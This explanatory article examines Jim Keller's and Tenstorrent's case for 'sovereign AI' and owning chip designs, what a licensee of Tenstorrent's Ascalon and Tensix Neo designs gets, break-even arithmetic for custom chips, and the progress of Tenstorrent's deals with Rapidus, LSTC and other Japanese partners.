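# Jim Keller on sovereign AI and licensing chip designs to nations and companies

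## What does Jim Keller say about owning AI and chip technology?

Jim Keller is an American computer engineer and the chief executive of Tenstorrent, which designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Tenstorrent sells complete AI computers and licenses its designs to customers who want to build their own chips. Keller argues that companies gain by owning the technology their AI runs on, which most now buy from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market. His colleagues, and Tenstorrent in its press releases, extend the argument to nations. They call the aim "sovereign AI", meaning that a country, or by extension a company, controls the AI systems and hardware it depends on.

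Keller has twice built in-house chips for companies that had relied on other people's, first at Apple and later at Tesla. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jim Keller* (2024), he describes spending about fifteen years at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), where he was co-architect of two Alpha processors, and then joining AMD, where he helped write the 64-bit specification for PC and server processors. At Apple he worked on the early iPhone chips. He returned to AMD when it was failing, to design its Zen processors. He then moved to Tesla, where his team had a self-driving chip running in a car after about twenty months, and later to Intel, where he ran a group of 10,000 people. He joined Tenstorrent as president and technology chief in January 2021, as Pressman reported in *Former Intel and Apple design star Jim Keller joins A.I. chip startup* (2021). He became chief executive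 two years later.

Ljubisa Bajic, Milos Trajkovic and Ivan Hamer founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016, and Keller was an early investor. Its best-selling product is Galaxy, a server that holds 32 of the company's Blackhole chips. Customers can also license its designs for Ascalon, a family of general-purpose processor cores, or Tensix Neo, a core for AI work. In October 2026 investors invested another $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, as Wheatley reported in *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* (2026).

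### The parts of a chip that someone can own

Owning a chip can mean several things, because different companies usually do different parts of the work. Foundries are factories that make chips for the companies that designed them. They name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 2nm (two nanometres) for a leading-edge generation, but the length doesn't match any measurement on the chip. Designers rarely create every part of a chip themselves, so they license chip IP (intellectual property), meaning reusable designs for parts of a chip, and build these into their own designs. One such part may be an AI accelerator, which does the matrix arithmetic that AI models need. A company can also design just a chiplet, a small chip that a manufacturer packages with others to work as one processor.

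Every processor has an instruction set, the list of commands it can carry out, and programmers must write or translate their software for that list. Arm, a British company, charges for the use of its instruction set and processor designs. RISC-V is an open-standard instruction set that anyone may use without a licence fee, but processors built on it can still be proprietary. Tenstorrent, for example, charges for its RISC-V processor, Ascalon.

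### What "sovereign AI" means

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes sovereign AI as the idea that national governments should develop, control and govern AI for growth, security and strategic autonomy, but it calls the term ill-defined. Some governments mean control of every layer, from chips to software. Others want to depend less on foreign companies and mean AI models trained on domestic data. The difference matters to chip sellers because a country can meet the second definition with models that run entirely on Nvidia hardware. Another CSET piece compares the World Economic Forum's definition, which is about domestic capabilities, with IBM's, which covers any organisation or nation that can control its own AI technology. Keller talks mostly about companies, so IBM's definition fits him better.

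Few analysts think full independence is possible. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* calls self-sufficiency in AI development practically impossible, and CSET considers full sovereignty infeasible for most nations and sees hybrids emerging instead. CSET worries that access through foreign companies can end, or come with conditions, when politics shift. That fear is the main political motive for sovereign AI, but Keller's own argument starts with a complaint about price.

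### Keller's case for ownership

In *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines*, an August 2023 interview for the trade site The Next Platform, the journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan asked Keller why anyone needed another AI accelerator. "Well, the world abhors monopoly," Keller said. He was talking about gross margin, the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it. In his view, a seller whose margin is well under 10 percent struggles to make money, and one whose margin is above 50 percent invites competition.

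Prickett Morgan objected that Groq, Cerebras, Graphcore, SambaNova and others had already entered the market, and none had succeeded to his satisfaction. High margins explain why challengers appear, but a buyer can't use them to predict which challenger will last. Results since then have been mixed. By June 2026, according to Sally Ward-Foxton's EE Times interview *Jim Keller* (2026), Cerebras had listed on the stock market with great success, while Nvidia had licensed technology from Groq to use alongside its own chips. Keller told her that some customers with $100 million orders at Nvidia, facing a year's wait, had bought $20 million Tenstorrent machines. Those customers were evidently attracted by availability as well as price.

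Keller told Prickett Morgan that a company that builds its own product controls it and no longer pays a supplier a gross margin of 60 or 80 percent. At those margins, the buyer pays two and a half to five times what the hardware costs to make. Keller had seen a company avoid such margins at Apple, which bought finished wafers directly from Samsung and later from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In the oral history, he says that avoiding the "margin stack" got Apple twice as many transistors as some competitors for the same chip cost.

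Apple sells phones in enormous numbers, though, and the saving depends on volume. To use invented figures, suppose a vendor charges $10,000 for a chip at an 80 percent margin. A buyer who has an equivalent chip made for $2,000 saves $8,000 on each one. If the design costs $400 million, the buyer needs 50,000 chips to break even, and more once licence fees are included. Licensing reduces the design bill but doesn't eliminate it, and Keller concedes that hardware is expensive to create. The carmakers he was courting in 2023 could plausibly need enough chips to break even. He said many of them wanted to own their systems and stop depending on Nvidia and Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance chips. Breaking even would be much harder for a small country that needs a few thousand accelerators.

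Tenstorrent wanted a general-purpose processor to work beside its AI cores, and Keller asked Arm for a licence. By his account, it was too expensive and Arm did not want to modify the design, so Tenstorrent built its own RISC-V processor. This is only Keller's side of the negotiation, and he gave Prickett Morgan no figures. He also told the Computer History Museum in July 2024 that he wanted RISC-V so he could change all the pieces as he liked. In an undated interview with Ian Cutress, quoted on Tenstorrent's *TechTechPotato* page, he objected to having to "ask somebody for permission to add a data type". A data type is a number format. AI designers keep adopting shorter ones, which save memory and energy, and a company that cannot alter its processor has to wait until the supplier supports them.

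All this gave Tenstorrent freedom, but a customer who licenses Ascalon is in roughly the same position Keller was in with Arm, and can change the design only as far as the contract allows.

Keller also told Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that high-end AI was so expensive that users could run it only on "somebody else's computer". He was answering questions by email for METI's sponsored article *Legendary software engineer Jim Keller on the significance of an alliance* (2024). Tenstorrent wanted to cut the cost and license its technology so that more companies could build AI into their own products. Neither party was neutral, since the ministry was subsidising Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry company and a Tenstorrent partner. But Keller had made a similar argument to Prickett Morgan a year earlier, saying that growing companies find they pay three times as much or more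 to run AI in the cloud as in their own data centres, depending on what they buy and how long they spread the cost.

That argument supports owning machines, and it applies equally to a company that buys an Nvidia server and runs it on its own premises. The case for owning a chip design also depends on the points about margins and modification. Tenstorrent's own marketing blurs the two kinds of ownership. In a November 2026 release, *Tenstorrent and ConfidentialMind Partner to Deliver Sovereign AI on Open Hardware*, Tenstorrent manager Grant Jensen says customers want AI capacity "they own outright", but he is offering them a Galaxy server.

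Keller bases his case for open technology on history. When people moved from Unix, an older and largely proprietary family of operating systems, to the free system Linux, "nobody went back", he told Prickett Morgan. He also described twenty AI chip companies that each had fifty people spend two years building the same thing, which would have gone faster if they had worked together. He told Bloomberg, in *Bezos backs AI chipmaker vying with Nvidia at $2.6 billion value* (2024), that open source attracts engineers, and admitted that it was "a little bit of a passion project". In his boldest claim, which Ward-Foxton reported in *Jim Keller on AI, RISC-V, Tenstorrent's Move to Edge IP* (2023), he predicted in June 2023 that RISC-V would take over all data centres within five to ten years, and the earliest of those dates is still eighteen months away.

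Linux may be too optimistic a precedent for AI. Prickett Morgan pointed out that OpenAI had become more closed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Keller agreed that openness in AI was uneven. Even if users never willingly leave an open system, its makers can keep the next one closed. Tenstorrent's hardware was not fully open at the time either. Keller said it contained too many proprietary pieces to release, and that he hoped to publish a cleaned-up version.

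### From companies to countries

Keller has said little directly about nations owning AI. The closest statement is a paraphrase in Ward-Foxton's 2026 interview, which says that sovereign infrastructure projects and the big frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced models) both want to control their own destiny in hardware and software. He was discussing possible deals for Tenstorrent and describing what customers want. He did not say there that countries ought to own their chips, or how much of the supply chain they would need. When METI asked him about Japan's place in the industry, he praised its equipment makers, materials and engineers. The sentence about Japan's economic security in METI's article is the ministry's, not his.

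Keller's own case for owning AI and chip technology is almost entirely commercial. Margins, design freedom and the appeal of open standards matter as much to a carmaker as to a ministry. His line about somebody else's computer is about cost. It could also support a political argument, because the owner of a computer can decide who uses it, but Keller doesn't make that argument.

Keith Witek, Tenstorrent's chief operating officer, makes the political argument directly. Witek is a lawyer whom Keller hired at Tesla to handle about 35 supply and IP contracts for the self-driving chip, so he knows how many outside companies contribute to a chip that a company calls its own. The Cyprus Mail reported that, at a conference in Limassol in May 2026, he defined sovereignty in terms of technology that a nation controls and can run by itself, protect from "third-party forces" and maintain without foreign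 help. He warned that AI could be the first computing revolution to concentrate power among infrastructure owners, whereas earlier ones had spread access.

Taken literally, that definition is very demanding. Witek then gave most of it back: "A country cannot control everything". His presentation listed the choke points where the world depends on one or a few suppliers:

- chip-design software (CAD), central processors, graphics and AI
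- fabric, the connections that carry data between processors, along with modems and DRAM, the standard type of computer memory
- foundries and EUV, the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns
- cloud services, operating systems and other software

A Tenstorrent licence addresses the entry for processors and, on a generous reading, the one for AI. The licensee still depends on others for a foundry, memory and design software. Witek advised countries to find the product in which they can offer the world something distinctive, secure control of the technology that product needs, and rely on partners for the rest. This is close to what Brookings (2026) calls "managed interdependence", in which countries map their dependencies layer by layer and diversify their suppliers. Brookings puts more emphasis on reducing risk and Witek on profit. He cited average operating margins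 of 37 percent at Microsoft and 29 percent at Intel between 1995 and 2014, against 5 percent for others. He and Keller both see high margins as the reward for controlling a scarce layer, and both would like their customers to control one.

Some officials think even selective ownership is a mistake. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (2026) recounts a June 2026 speech in which Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that countries that try to own their computing power, data and models will end up with undersized copies of what others achieved a year earlier. Helberg speaks for a government that promotes American AI exports, but his objection is also a serious one for Keller's position, because a chip takes years to design and the market leader keeps improving in the meantime. Licensing partly answers the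 objection by letting the buyer start from a current design, provided the licensor keeps up with the market leader.

Keller also has a commercial interest in what he recommends. A customer who avoids Nvidia's margin by licensing from Tenstorrent pays Tenstorrent instead, and every company that adopts RISC-V enlarges the market for Ascalon. His evidence from Apple deserves more weight than his forecasts because it concerns results from before he had such technology to sell, though he was selling it when he told the story. He told Prickett Morgan that Tenstorrent's target was to make AI training five to ten times cheaper than on comparable systems built with GPUs, the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for AI.

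Tenstorrent has the same interest in the political version. It has been seeking Canadian federal money and contracts by promising to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to a report by The Logic, excerpted by Design & Reuse in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* in November 2026. It had moved its headquarters to the United States three years earlier. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns of this kind of situation, in which private suppliers define sovereignty on their own terms. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Tenstorrent's rival Nvidia, also urges nations to have independent AI infrastructure, as Zuhair reports in *“No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI,” Says NVIDIA CEO*.

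The company licensing the technology may also be sold. In June 2026, Shilov relayed a report that the chipmaker Qualcomm was considering a bid of $8 billion to $10 billion for Tenstorrent (*Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*, 2026). Keller declined to comment on takeover reports and told Ward-Foxton that Tenstorrent was aiming for a stock-market listing. In 2023, Prickett Morgan had asked him how Tenstorrent would avoid becoming what Arm became after the investment group SoftBank bought it. Keller answered that Tenstorrent was, at the moment, funded by venture investors who wanted to see the technology work and sell.

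## What does a buyer get when it licenses Tenstorrent's designs?

Tenstorrent licensed other companies' designs before it licensed out its own. In 2021 it licensed the X280, a general-purpose RISC-V core from the American firm SiFive, to run ordinary software beside its AI cores, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jim Keller-Led Tenstorrent Licenses RISC-V for AI*. Two years later it licensed Arteris's design for the network that carries data around its chips. That freed its engineers to concentrate on their own processors, according to the announcement in insideHPC's *Tenstorrent Selects Arteris IP for HPC RISC-V Chiplets* (2023). Tenstorrent's customers can now do much the same by licensing existing designs and putting their own engineers on the rest.

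Tenstorrent did not plan to license its designs. After Keller gave up on Arm and started a RISC-V processor, customers asked to license the processor on its own, which he told Prickett Morgan was a pleasant surprise. Some then asked for the AI core too, if Tenstorrent could show them working silicon. "We were building this IP for our own products," David Bennett, then the company's chief customer officer, said in Hemmadi's *The Canadian startup helping companies break away from Nvidia* (2024). For about two years Tenstorrent licensed only to selected partners, and in September 2025 it opened the offer to everyone. Aniket Saha, its vice president of product strategy, said in EE Times' *Tenstorrent Productizes RISC-V CPU And AI IP* (2025) that most of the company's bookings up to then had come from licensing.

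### The designs on offer in 2026

Ascalon comes in four sizes, X, H, S and U, with the smaller three derived from the X. XPU.pub's *Tenstorrent Licenses Ascalon RISC-V CPU and Tensix Neo NPU IP* says the X can decode eight instructions at once. Saha presents it as a competitor to Arm's Neoverse V2 and V3 server cores. In December 2025, Tenstorrent reported that the X scored more than 22 per gigahertz of clock speed on SPECint2006, an older industry benchmark. Two months later, it reported a score of more than 21. These are the company's own figures, but XPU.pub also ranked the X among the fastest RISC-V cores available and expected a rival, Condor's Cuzco, to perform about as well.

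EE Times reported the release of the Ascalon S in September 2025, and Tenstorrent launched it again in Tokyo in mid-2026 as a processor for AI agents, which keep ordinary processors busy by calling on other software as they work. In its 2026 press release, published by Design & Reuse as *Tenstorrent Sets New Performance Records, Launches TT-Ascalon S, and Expands Across Japan*, the company gives the S about half the area of the Ascalon X and about 140 percent of its performance per square millimetre, which implies roughly 70 percent of the X's performance. In October 2026 the market research firm Counterpoint still counted only two designs as shipping, the Ascalon X and Tensix Neo, in a summary published by Design & Reuse as *Tenstorrent at The Open Frontier*.

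Tensix Neo is a building block for AI accelerators. Each block contains several small RISC-V cores and engines for vector and matrix arithmetic, and a customer repeats the block as often as its workload requires. The customer also chooses the memory size and number formats, including a four-bit format called FP4. The customer can use a simulator to try its AI models on different configurations before choosing one.

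Saha says Tenstorrent is the only company he knows of that uses the designs it licenses in its own chips. That is more reassuring for Tensix, which evolved through several generations of Tenstorrent's AI chips, than for Ascalon. In February 2026, *RISC-V CPU「TT-Ascalon」* by Tenstorrent engineer Yamada (山田, 2026) still listed SiFive's X280 as the core in the company's AI chips. His slides scheduled Atlantis, a development chip with eight Ascalon X cores, for the second quarter of that year.

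Besides licensing cores, Tenstorrent leads Open Chiplet Atlas, a set of common rules meant to let chiplets from different makers work together in one package. The rules cover each level from the physical connections to the software. Tenstorrent (2025) announced the project with more than 50 partners, including Rapidus and LG, and promised that the specifications would be royalty-free.

### From signature to finished chip

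A buyer can get a design as soft IP, hard IP or a chiplet. Soft IP is source code, called RTL (register-transfer level), that describes how data moves between a chip's storage elements on each tick of the clock. The buyer's engineers can read and change it, and adapt it to any suitable foundry. Hard IP is a finished layout of transistors and wires for one foundry's process, which saves work but is difficult to alter or move to another foundry. A chiplet can be packaged with the buyer's own chiplets. Keller told Prickett Morgan that Tenstorrent was flexible about the form, and that it expected to license its processor several times before making a chiplet itself. In the Japanese LSTC deal, Tenstorrent licensed Ascalon and also agreed to help turn it into a chiplet for Rapidus's 2nm process, as Shilov reported in *Tenstorrent Licenses RISC-V CPU IP to Build 2nm AI Accelerator for Edge* (2024).

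The buyer of soft IP has the most to do. It can begin by running its own programs on a simulated Ascalon, using an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip nobody has made yet. With the RTL, it also gets a large set of verification tools. Yamada lists test plans, test generators, models that measure how much of the design the tests have exercised, and reference models. One reference model is Whisper, an open-source simulator that Tenstorrent's *RISC-V CPU* page describes as crucial to verification. Engineers run the same program on the simulator and on the RTL, and a difference in the results points to a bug. They look for bugs before manufacturing because nobody can rewire a finished chip, and a serious mistake can mean paying to manufacture it again.

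The buyer can then change the design. Simple changes are a matter of settings, where the buyer chooses how many Ascalon cores a cluster has, from two to eight, and how much cache memory they share. A more ambitious buyer can add its own instructions, but then it also has to update the reference model and the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions. Yamada gives the example of a redesigned cluster in which a single core has a private cache, with a network to join many such cores. The more a buyer changes the original design, the less it can rely on Tenstorrent's existing testing.

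A processor core also needs other blocks around it to make a complete chip. Atlantis, for example, adds memory controllers, Ethernet, USB, a video decoder and a graphics processor from Imagination, another design licensor. Tenstorrent supplies some supporting blocks, such as those for security and power management, and the buyer gets the rest elsewhere. Saha says Ascalon's connections are specified as drop-in replacements for Arm's, so a company with an Arm-based chip should be able to swap the core and keep much of what surrounds it. Baya Systems, which licenses on-chip networks, announced in insideHPC's *Baya Systems Collaborates with Tenstorrent on Subsystem for TT-Ascalon Processors* (2025) that its product worked with Ascalon.

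Engineers then turn the whole design into a physical layout for the chosen foundry and send it there, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes the masks used to print the pattern, then makes the chips. Tenstorrent reports that Ascalon runs at more than 2.5 gigahertz on Samsung's SF4X process, but a buyer that chooses another process has to redo the layout and may get a different speed. When the first chips come back, the buyer's engineers use debugging circuits built into Ascalon to find out why something fails. The buyer pays the foundry for manufacturing and, according to Hemmadi, pays Tenstorrent royalties as it produces hardware. Tenstorrent also sells design services to customers who want help.

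### What the buyer may change, and what it owns

When Tenstorrent (2025) announced that Ascalon was available, it called its Innovation License "a path to ownership" for companies that want to customise their designs, and said partners could use it to build "differentiated and sovereign solutions". It did not say in the announcement who owns the changes a customer makes, whether the customer can pass the design on to others, or what happens to the licence if someone buys Tenstorrent. Saha told EE Times that a customer who wants to modify the design gets the entire code base and the tools to change and build on it, and that the demand had started in "sovereign compute markets". A licensor normally keeps its rights in the original, so "ownership" probably means holding a copy that the customer can alter.

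The permission's usefulness also depends on the customer's engineering team. Saha said Tenstorrent had modified designs for some early customers but would phase out the heavy modifications and hoped customers would do that work themselves. A carmaker with a chip division can do it, but a ministry would have to hire a team or pay a contractor.

Much of what surrounds the cores is open, though the cores themselves are not:

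| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| RISC-V instruction set | Open standard with no licence fee |
| Tenstorrent's AI software and the Whisper simulator | Open source |
| Open Chiplet Atlas specifications | Royalty-free |
| Ascalon and Tensix Neo designs | Proprietary; the buyer needs a licence and pays royalties |

One of Yamada's slides, which Tenstorrent Japan posted for anyone to read, bears the warning "Confidential – contains trade secrets".

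On its page *Own your silicon future*, Tenstorrent promises customers "no vendor lock-in". This mostly holds for Ascalon. The core complies with RVA23, a fixed list of features that lets the same software run on any RISC-V processor that supports them, so a customer could move to a competitor's core and keep its programs. It would lose any changes it had made to Ascalon. Tensix offers less protection, because no comparable standard covers its matrix engines. Anyone can read and adapt the open-source software for it, including the low-level programming layer TT-Metalium, but code tuned to Tensix hardware would need rewriting for another company's accelerator.

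Arm usually licenses a finished core that the customer can configure but not rewrite. EE Times notes that this is normal in the industry, because modified designs are very difficult to support. Arm also sells architecture licences, which let companies such as Apple and Qualcomm design their own cores from scratch if they keep to Arm's instruction set. In the blog post *ARM, RISC-V, and AI*, Chen sees that restriction as a drawback for AI designers who want to invent their own instructions, but grants that Arm's software is more mature. The Innovation License falls between Arm's two offers, since the customer starts with a working core and may rewrite it.

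Nvidia offers much less. Keller said in 2023 that Nvidia would not sell customers an IP block or customise one. It has since loosened that policy. Its NVLink Fusion programme, announced in May 2025, lets other companies build Nvidia's connection technology into their own processors and link them to Nvidia's, but it does not include Nvidia's GPU designs.

### Why Keller lets customers modify the designs

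Keller thinks chip designs lose their value quickly, which makes handing over source code less risky for a company that depends on its designs. Mamoru Nakano, who runs Tenstorrent's Japanese subsidiary, quotes him as saying that "Technology becomes outdated in just a year or two", so there is no need to hide it, and that Tenstorrent will keep moving ahead. The quotation is second-hand, from JETRO's *Positioning Japan at the Center of AI and Next-Generation Semiconductor Design* (2026), a profile by Japan's trade promotion agency. Nakano was explaining why Japanese trainees get to see current design data, but the reasoning applies equally to licensees. Keller also told Prickett Morgan that he welcomed customers who wanted to modify the technology, partly because he was confident that "we'll learn from whoever we partner with".

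Saha's explanation is more commercial. Tenstorrent will license to companies that compete with its own servers, and in 2025 one prospective customer was planning something very similar to those servers, with a different memory arrangement. If Tenstorrent loses a sale to such a company, it still collects the royalty.

Keller sees no point in hiding Tenstorrent's designs, but his reasoning should also concern buyers. The company plans a new generation of cores every 18 months, and a customer may need longer than that to get from a signed licence to a finished chip. The customer will therefore soon want to replace the design it licensed.

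### How many chips a buyer needs

Gaurav Gupta, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Hemmadi that avoiding Nvidia's and Arm's margins can bring "huge" savings, and that a chip built for one kind of AI can outperform a general one. But he argued that custom hardware makes sense only for companies that need enormous volumes, for instance to fill cloud data centres or fleets of self-driving cars, and that this might limit the market for licensors.

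The earlier break-even calculation can be written as a formula that includes the royalty, where N is the number of chips the buyer needs:

N = F / (P − c − r)

F is the cost of developing the chip, including any upfront licence fee. P is the price of a vendor's equivalent chip, c is the cost of making each of the buyer's own chips, and r is the royalty on each one. As another illustration, if development costs $340 million, the vendor charges $10,000, manufacturing costs $3,000 and the royalty is $200, the buyer saves $6,800 per chip and breaks even at 50,000 chips. If the price, manufacturing cost and royalty are each a tenth as much, as they might be for a car chip, the buyer saves $680 per chip and breaks even at 500,000 chips.

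In both cases the buyer would otherwise have paid the vendor $500 million. Gupta's point about volume is therefore better put in terms of money. At these margins, a custom chip pays off only for a buyer who would otherwise spend $500 million on the vendor's product before the design goes out of date.

Doubling the royalty to $400 raises the first break-even point only to about 51,500 chips. The chip's performance matters far more. If the buyer's chip does 70 percent of the work of the vendor's, it replaces only $7,000 worth of the vendor's product, and the break-even point rises to almost 90,000. A price cut by the vendor would have the same effect.

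Tenstorrent's answer to Gupta is that F can fall. At a company event in September 2025, described in Tenstorrent's *The Open Hardware Revolution*, Keller said of chips, "Every year this stuff gets more and more expensive." He wants to reverse that. Bennett told Hemmadi that licensing would cut both the cost of custom chips and the time they take. A buyer that starts from a tested core doesn't have to design one, and with chiplets it may need to design only the piece that makes its product different. If that halved F in the example, the break-even point would also halve, to 25,000 chips.

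Open Chiplet Atlas includes a free design, the Harness, for the parts that every chiplet needs, such as security, start-up, debugging and the links to its neighbours. Tenstorrent says the Harness lowers one-off engineering costs but gives no figure. The company released a test version in October 2026 and is aiming for a full release in January 2027, according to Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent Releases Open Source Beta of the Open Chiplet Atlas® (OCA) Harness*. A buyer with a licence and the Harness still pays for the physical layout, the masks, the packaging and the testing of whatever it has changed.

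Smaller users could share the cost. Saha told EE Times that Arm tends to pass over industrial and medical customers because their volumes are low, and that Tenstorrent saw ways to combine some of that demand. For example, one chip company could license Ascalon and sell the same chip to many suppliers of hospital equipment. Those suppliers would gain another vendor, but someone else would still control the chip they buy.

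A government may build its own chip at a loss because it values control, and the formula then gives the price of that control. With the first set of figures, a country that needs only 10,000 chips would spend $340 million on development and save $68 million on the chips, so control would cost it $272 million.

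## What have the deals in Japan and Korea produced?

As of December 2026, Tenstorrent's deals in Japan and Korea have led to investments, design licences and one large server installation, but no product on sale appears to contain a licensed design. In Japan, the state has driven most of the work as part of its effort to rebuild its chip industry. In Korea, Tenstorrent has dealt mainly with large companies that wanted chips for their own products.

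### An agreement with a foundry that had no factory

Tenstorrent's work with the Japanese government began at RISC-V Day Tokyo in June 2023. Hisashi Saito, a METI official who had spent about ten years as a chip engineer, saw Keller's name among the speakers and asked the organiser to arrange a meeting. Saito described Japan's chip policies and the problems he expected. In METI's article, he recalls being surprised at how fast Keller made decisions and says plans for cooperation took shape as they talked.

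In November 2023, Keller and Atsuyoshi Koike, president of Rapidus, signed an agreement to develop AI chips together. Koike called it a memorandum of cooperation, which usually records intentions rather than orders. In February 2024, the two companies extended the agreement to manufacturing.

Rapidus was then fifteen months old. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, had invested in it, and it had never made a chip for anyone. METI asked Keller why he had chosen a foundry with no track record. He said that doing something new requires working with new players, that Koike and his team were very experienced, and that he liked their focus on speed, both in building the factory and in making each chip. Keller wants to build computers faster, and he called a foundry partner with the same aim "really important".

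The first reason explains why Keller would want a new foundry, but it isn't evidence that Rapidus could make 2nm chips. The team's experience is stronger evidence, though few engineers anywhere had worked on 2nm. Speed is the easiest reason to check, and Rapidus has since fallen behind its own schedule. Keller was not risking much, however. TSMC makes the Blackhole chips in Tenstorrent's servers, so a failure at Rapidus would not have stopped Tenstorrent's main business.

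### Who supplies what in the LSTC chip

The first real project followed in February 2024, when Japan's Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), a government-backed research body, chose Tenstorrent as its partner for an edge AI accelerator. An edge chip runs AI models in or near the devices that use them, instead of in a distant data centre. Rapidus was to make the accelerator on its 2nm process and package it. LSTC's chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, was also chairman of Rapidus, so the foundry had not really won this customer on the open market.

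Reports differed on what Tenstorrent had licensed. Shilov wrote at the start of his article that LSTC had licensed both processor and AI designs, but later inferred that the deal excluded Tenstorrent's Tensix AI cores. The Japan Times reported that Tenstorrent would license its design for part of the accelerator and help design the whole chip.

Shilov's inference was right. In Tenstorrent's original announcement (2024), Wei-Han Lien, chief architect of its RISC-V products, said the accelerator would combine "LSTC's AI chiplet" with Tenstorrent's RISC-V and peripheral chiplets. Tenstorrent (2026) likewise describes its contribution as the RISC-V CPU chiplet. The confusion probably arose because Tenstorrent is an AI chip company and was helping to design an AI chip.

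| Part of the project | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| AI chiplet | LSTC |
| General-purpose processor chiplet, based on Ascalon | Tenstorrent, working with LSTC |
| Peripheral chiplet, for supporting functions | Tenstorrent, under the 2024 plan |
| Manufacturing and packaging | Rapidus |

This arrangement gives Japan more than a licence for a finished AI core would have, because LSTC has to design the part that does the AI arithmetic and can keep what it learns. LSTC depends on Tenstorrent for the processor that runs ordinary software and coordinates the work, but that part is easier to replace, since other companies also sell RISC-V cores. The arrangement is also harder for LSTC, because it can't fall back on an AI core that Tenstorrent has already tested in its own products.

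Almost three years after it was announced, the LSTC deal has produced a licence and joint design work, but apparently no chip. Nobody appears to have announced a tape-out. Tenstorrent's mid-2026 release covers the project in one sentence, in the present tense, and mentions neither a tape-out nor a test chip. If the project had reached that point, Tenstorrent would have had good reason to mention it at a Tokyo event with Rapidus on stage.

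### Rapidus at the end of 2026

Even a finished design could not be manufactured until Rapidus was ready. The company started its pilot line in Chitose, Hokkaido, in April 2025 and has since made a prototype with 2nm transistors. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in July that Rapidus had 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume.

Rapidus's transistors seem to work better than the circuits made from them. The company uses a gate-all-around design, in which the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had shown working transistors of this kind but was having trouble building them into SRAM cells. SRAM is the fast memory that nearly every processor has on the chip. Ascalon's caches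 need it, and so would almost any AI chiplet, so a foundry must be able to make SRAM reliably before it can make this accelerator.

Rapidus had long promised mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2027 to March 2028. On November 11, 2026, a spokesperson said this was still the target and that research and development details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*. Three weeks later the company postponed part of the plan. It still intends to start on time with standard 2nm chips for products such as cars and robots, but chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 (which starts in April 2028) or later, according to Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028*, which cites the business newspaper Nikkei.

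Rapidus attributes the delay to rising demands from potential customers, with its spokesperson saying that chip designers keep asking for more because AI is advancing so fast. But Nikkei also reported technical problems, according to a Chinese summary by 环球网, *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). To lay out a chip, a foundry's customers need a process design kit, which is a package of rules and models. Rapidus had planned to release a standard kit and a high-performance kit by March 2027, but the high-performance kit needs substantial rework. Nikkei also reported problems with the techniques needed for stable production, and slow progress on memory cells.

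Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, will probably take time to improve even after production begins. Rapidus keeps its development data confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much improvement it still needs. TSMC, its largest competitor, is already well ahead and has been mass-producing 2nm chips for Apple since the summer of 2026.

The LSTC accelerator might avoid the longer delay that comes with the high-performance kit. It is meant for edge devices, which suggests it will use the standard kit, although neither partner has said which one it will use. If it does, Rapidus could begin making it in late 2027 or early 2028, provided the memory problem is solved and the design is ready.

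Rapidus has enough money for now, but it has yet to sell a chip commercially. The Japanese government has given it $15 billion in support, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). In 2024, METI put the support at 920 billion yen, or roughly $6 billion. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) gives a much smaller total of 424.95 billion yen, or about $2.7 billion, after a state agency bought more shares in June. That figure apparently covers only the company's capital, not the research subsidies.

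Rapidus also had help developing its process. IBM, the American computer company, transferred its 2nm technology to Rapidus in 2022, and Rapidus prints its patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the LSTC chip goes into production, Japan will have designed its AI chiplet and manufactured the whole chip at home, but with an American processor design and a manufacturing process that began in an American laboratory. That would still reduce Japan's dependence on factories in Taiwan, which is what METI meant when it wrote that Rapidus would help correct the concentration of advanced production.

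### Training engineers and a second state project

Japan is also funding a $50 million programme to send up to 200 of its engineers to work with Tenstorrent's design teams in the United States. If all 200 places are filled, that comes to $250,000 per engineer, roughly what a company might spend on employing one for a year or two. Japan is buying experience rather than a stake in Tenstorrent or a licence. A licensee needs that experience if it wants to alter a processor core and not just install it.

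When METI asked about training, Keller said a country needs to attract students from high school, teach them basics like mathematics and computer architecture, give them internships at companies doing new things, and offer them worthwhile careers. "And you can't leave any piece of that out," he added. Tenstorrent takes dozens of interns a year, and many come back. The programme for Japan gives working engineers something like the internship stage.

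In mid-2026 Tenstorrent still described the programme as "up to 200" engineers, the same ceiling as at the start, and did not say how many had taken part or gone home. An engineer who has worked on Ascalon can use that experience at another Japanese chip company even if Rapidus never makes the LSTC accelerator, but could also take a job in California.

In October 2026 the state research agency NEDO (New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization) selected Tenstorrent for another project, with Preferred Networks (PFN). PFN is a Tokyo company that has designed its own AI processors, the MN-Core series, and trained its own language model. The five-year project concerns processors that combine electronics with photonics, the use of light to carry data. Sending data between chips as light can use less energy than sending it over electrical wires, which matters as AI systems spread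 across more chips.

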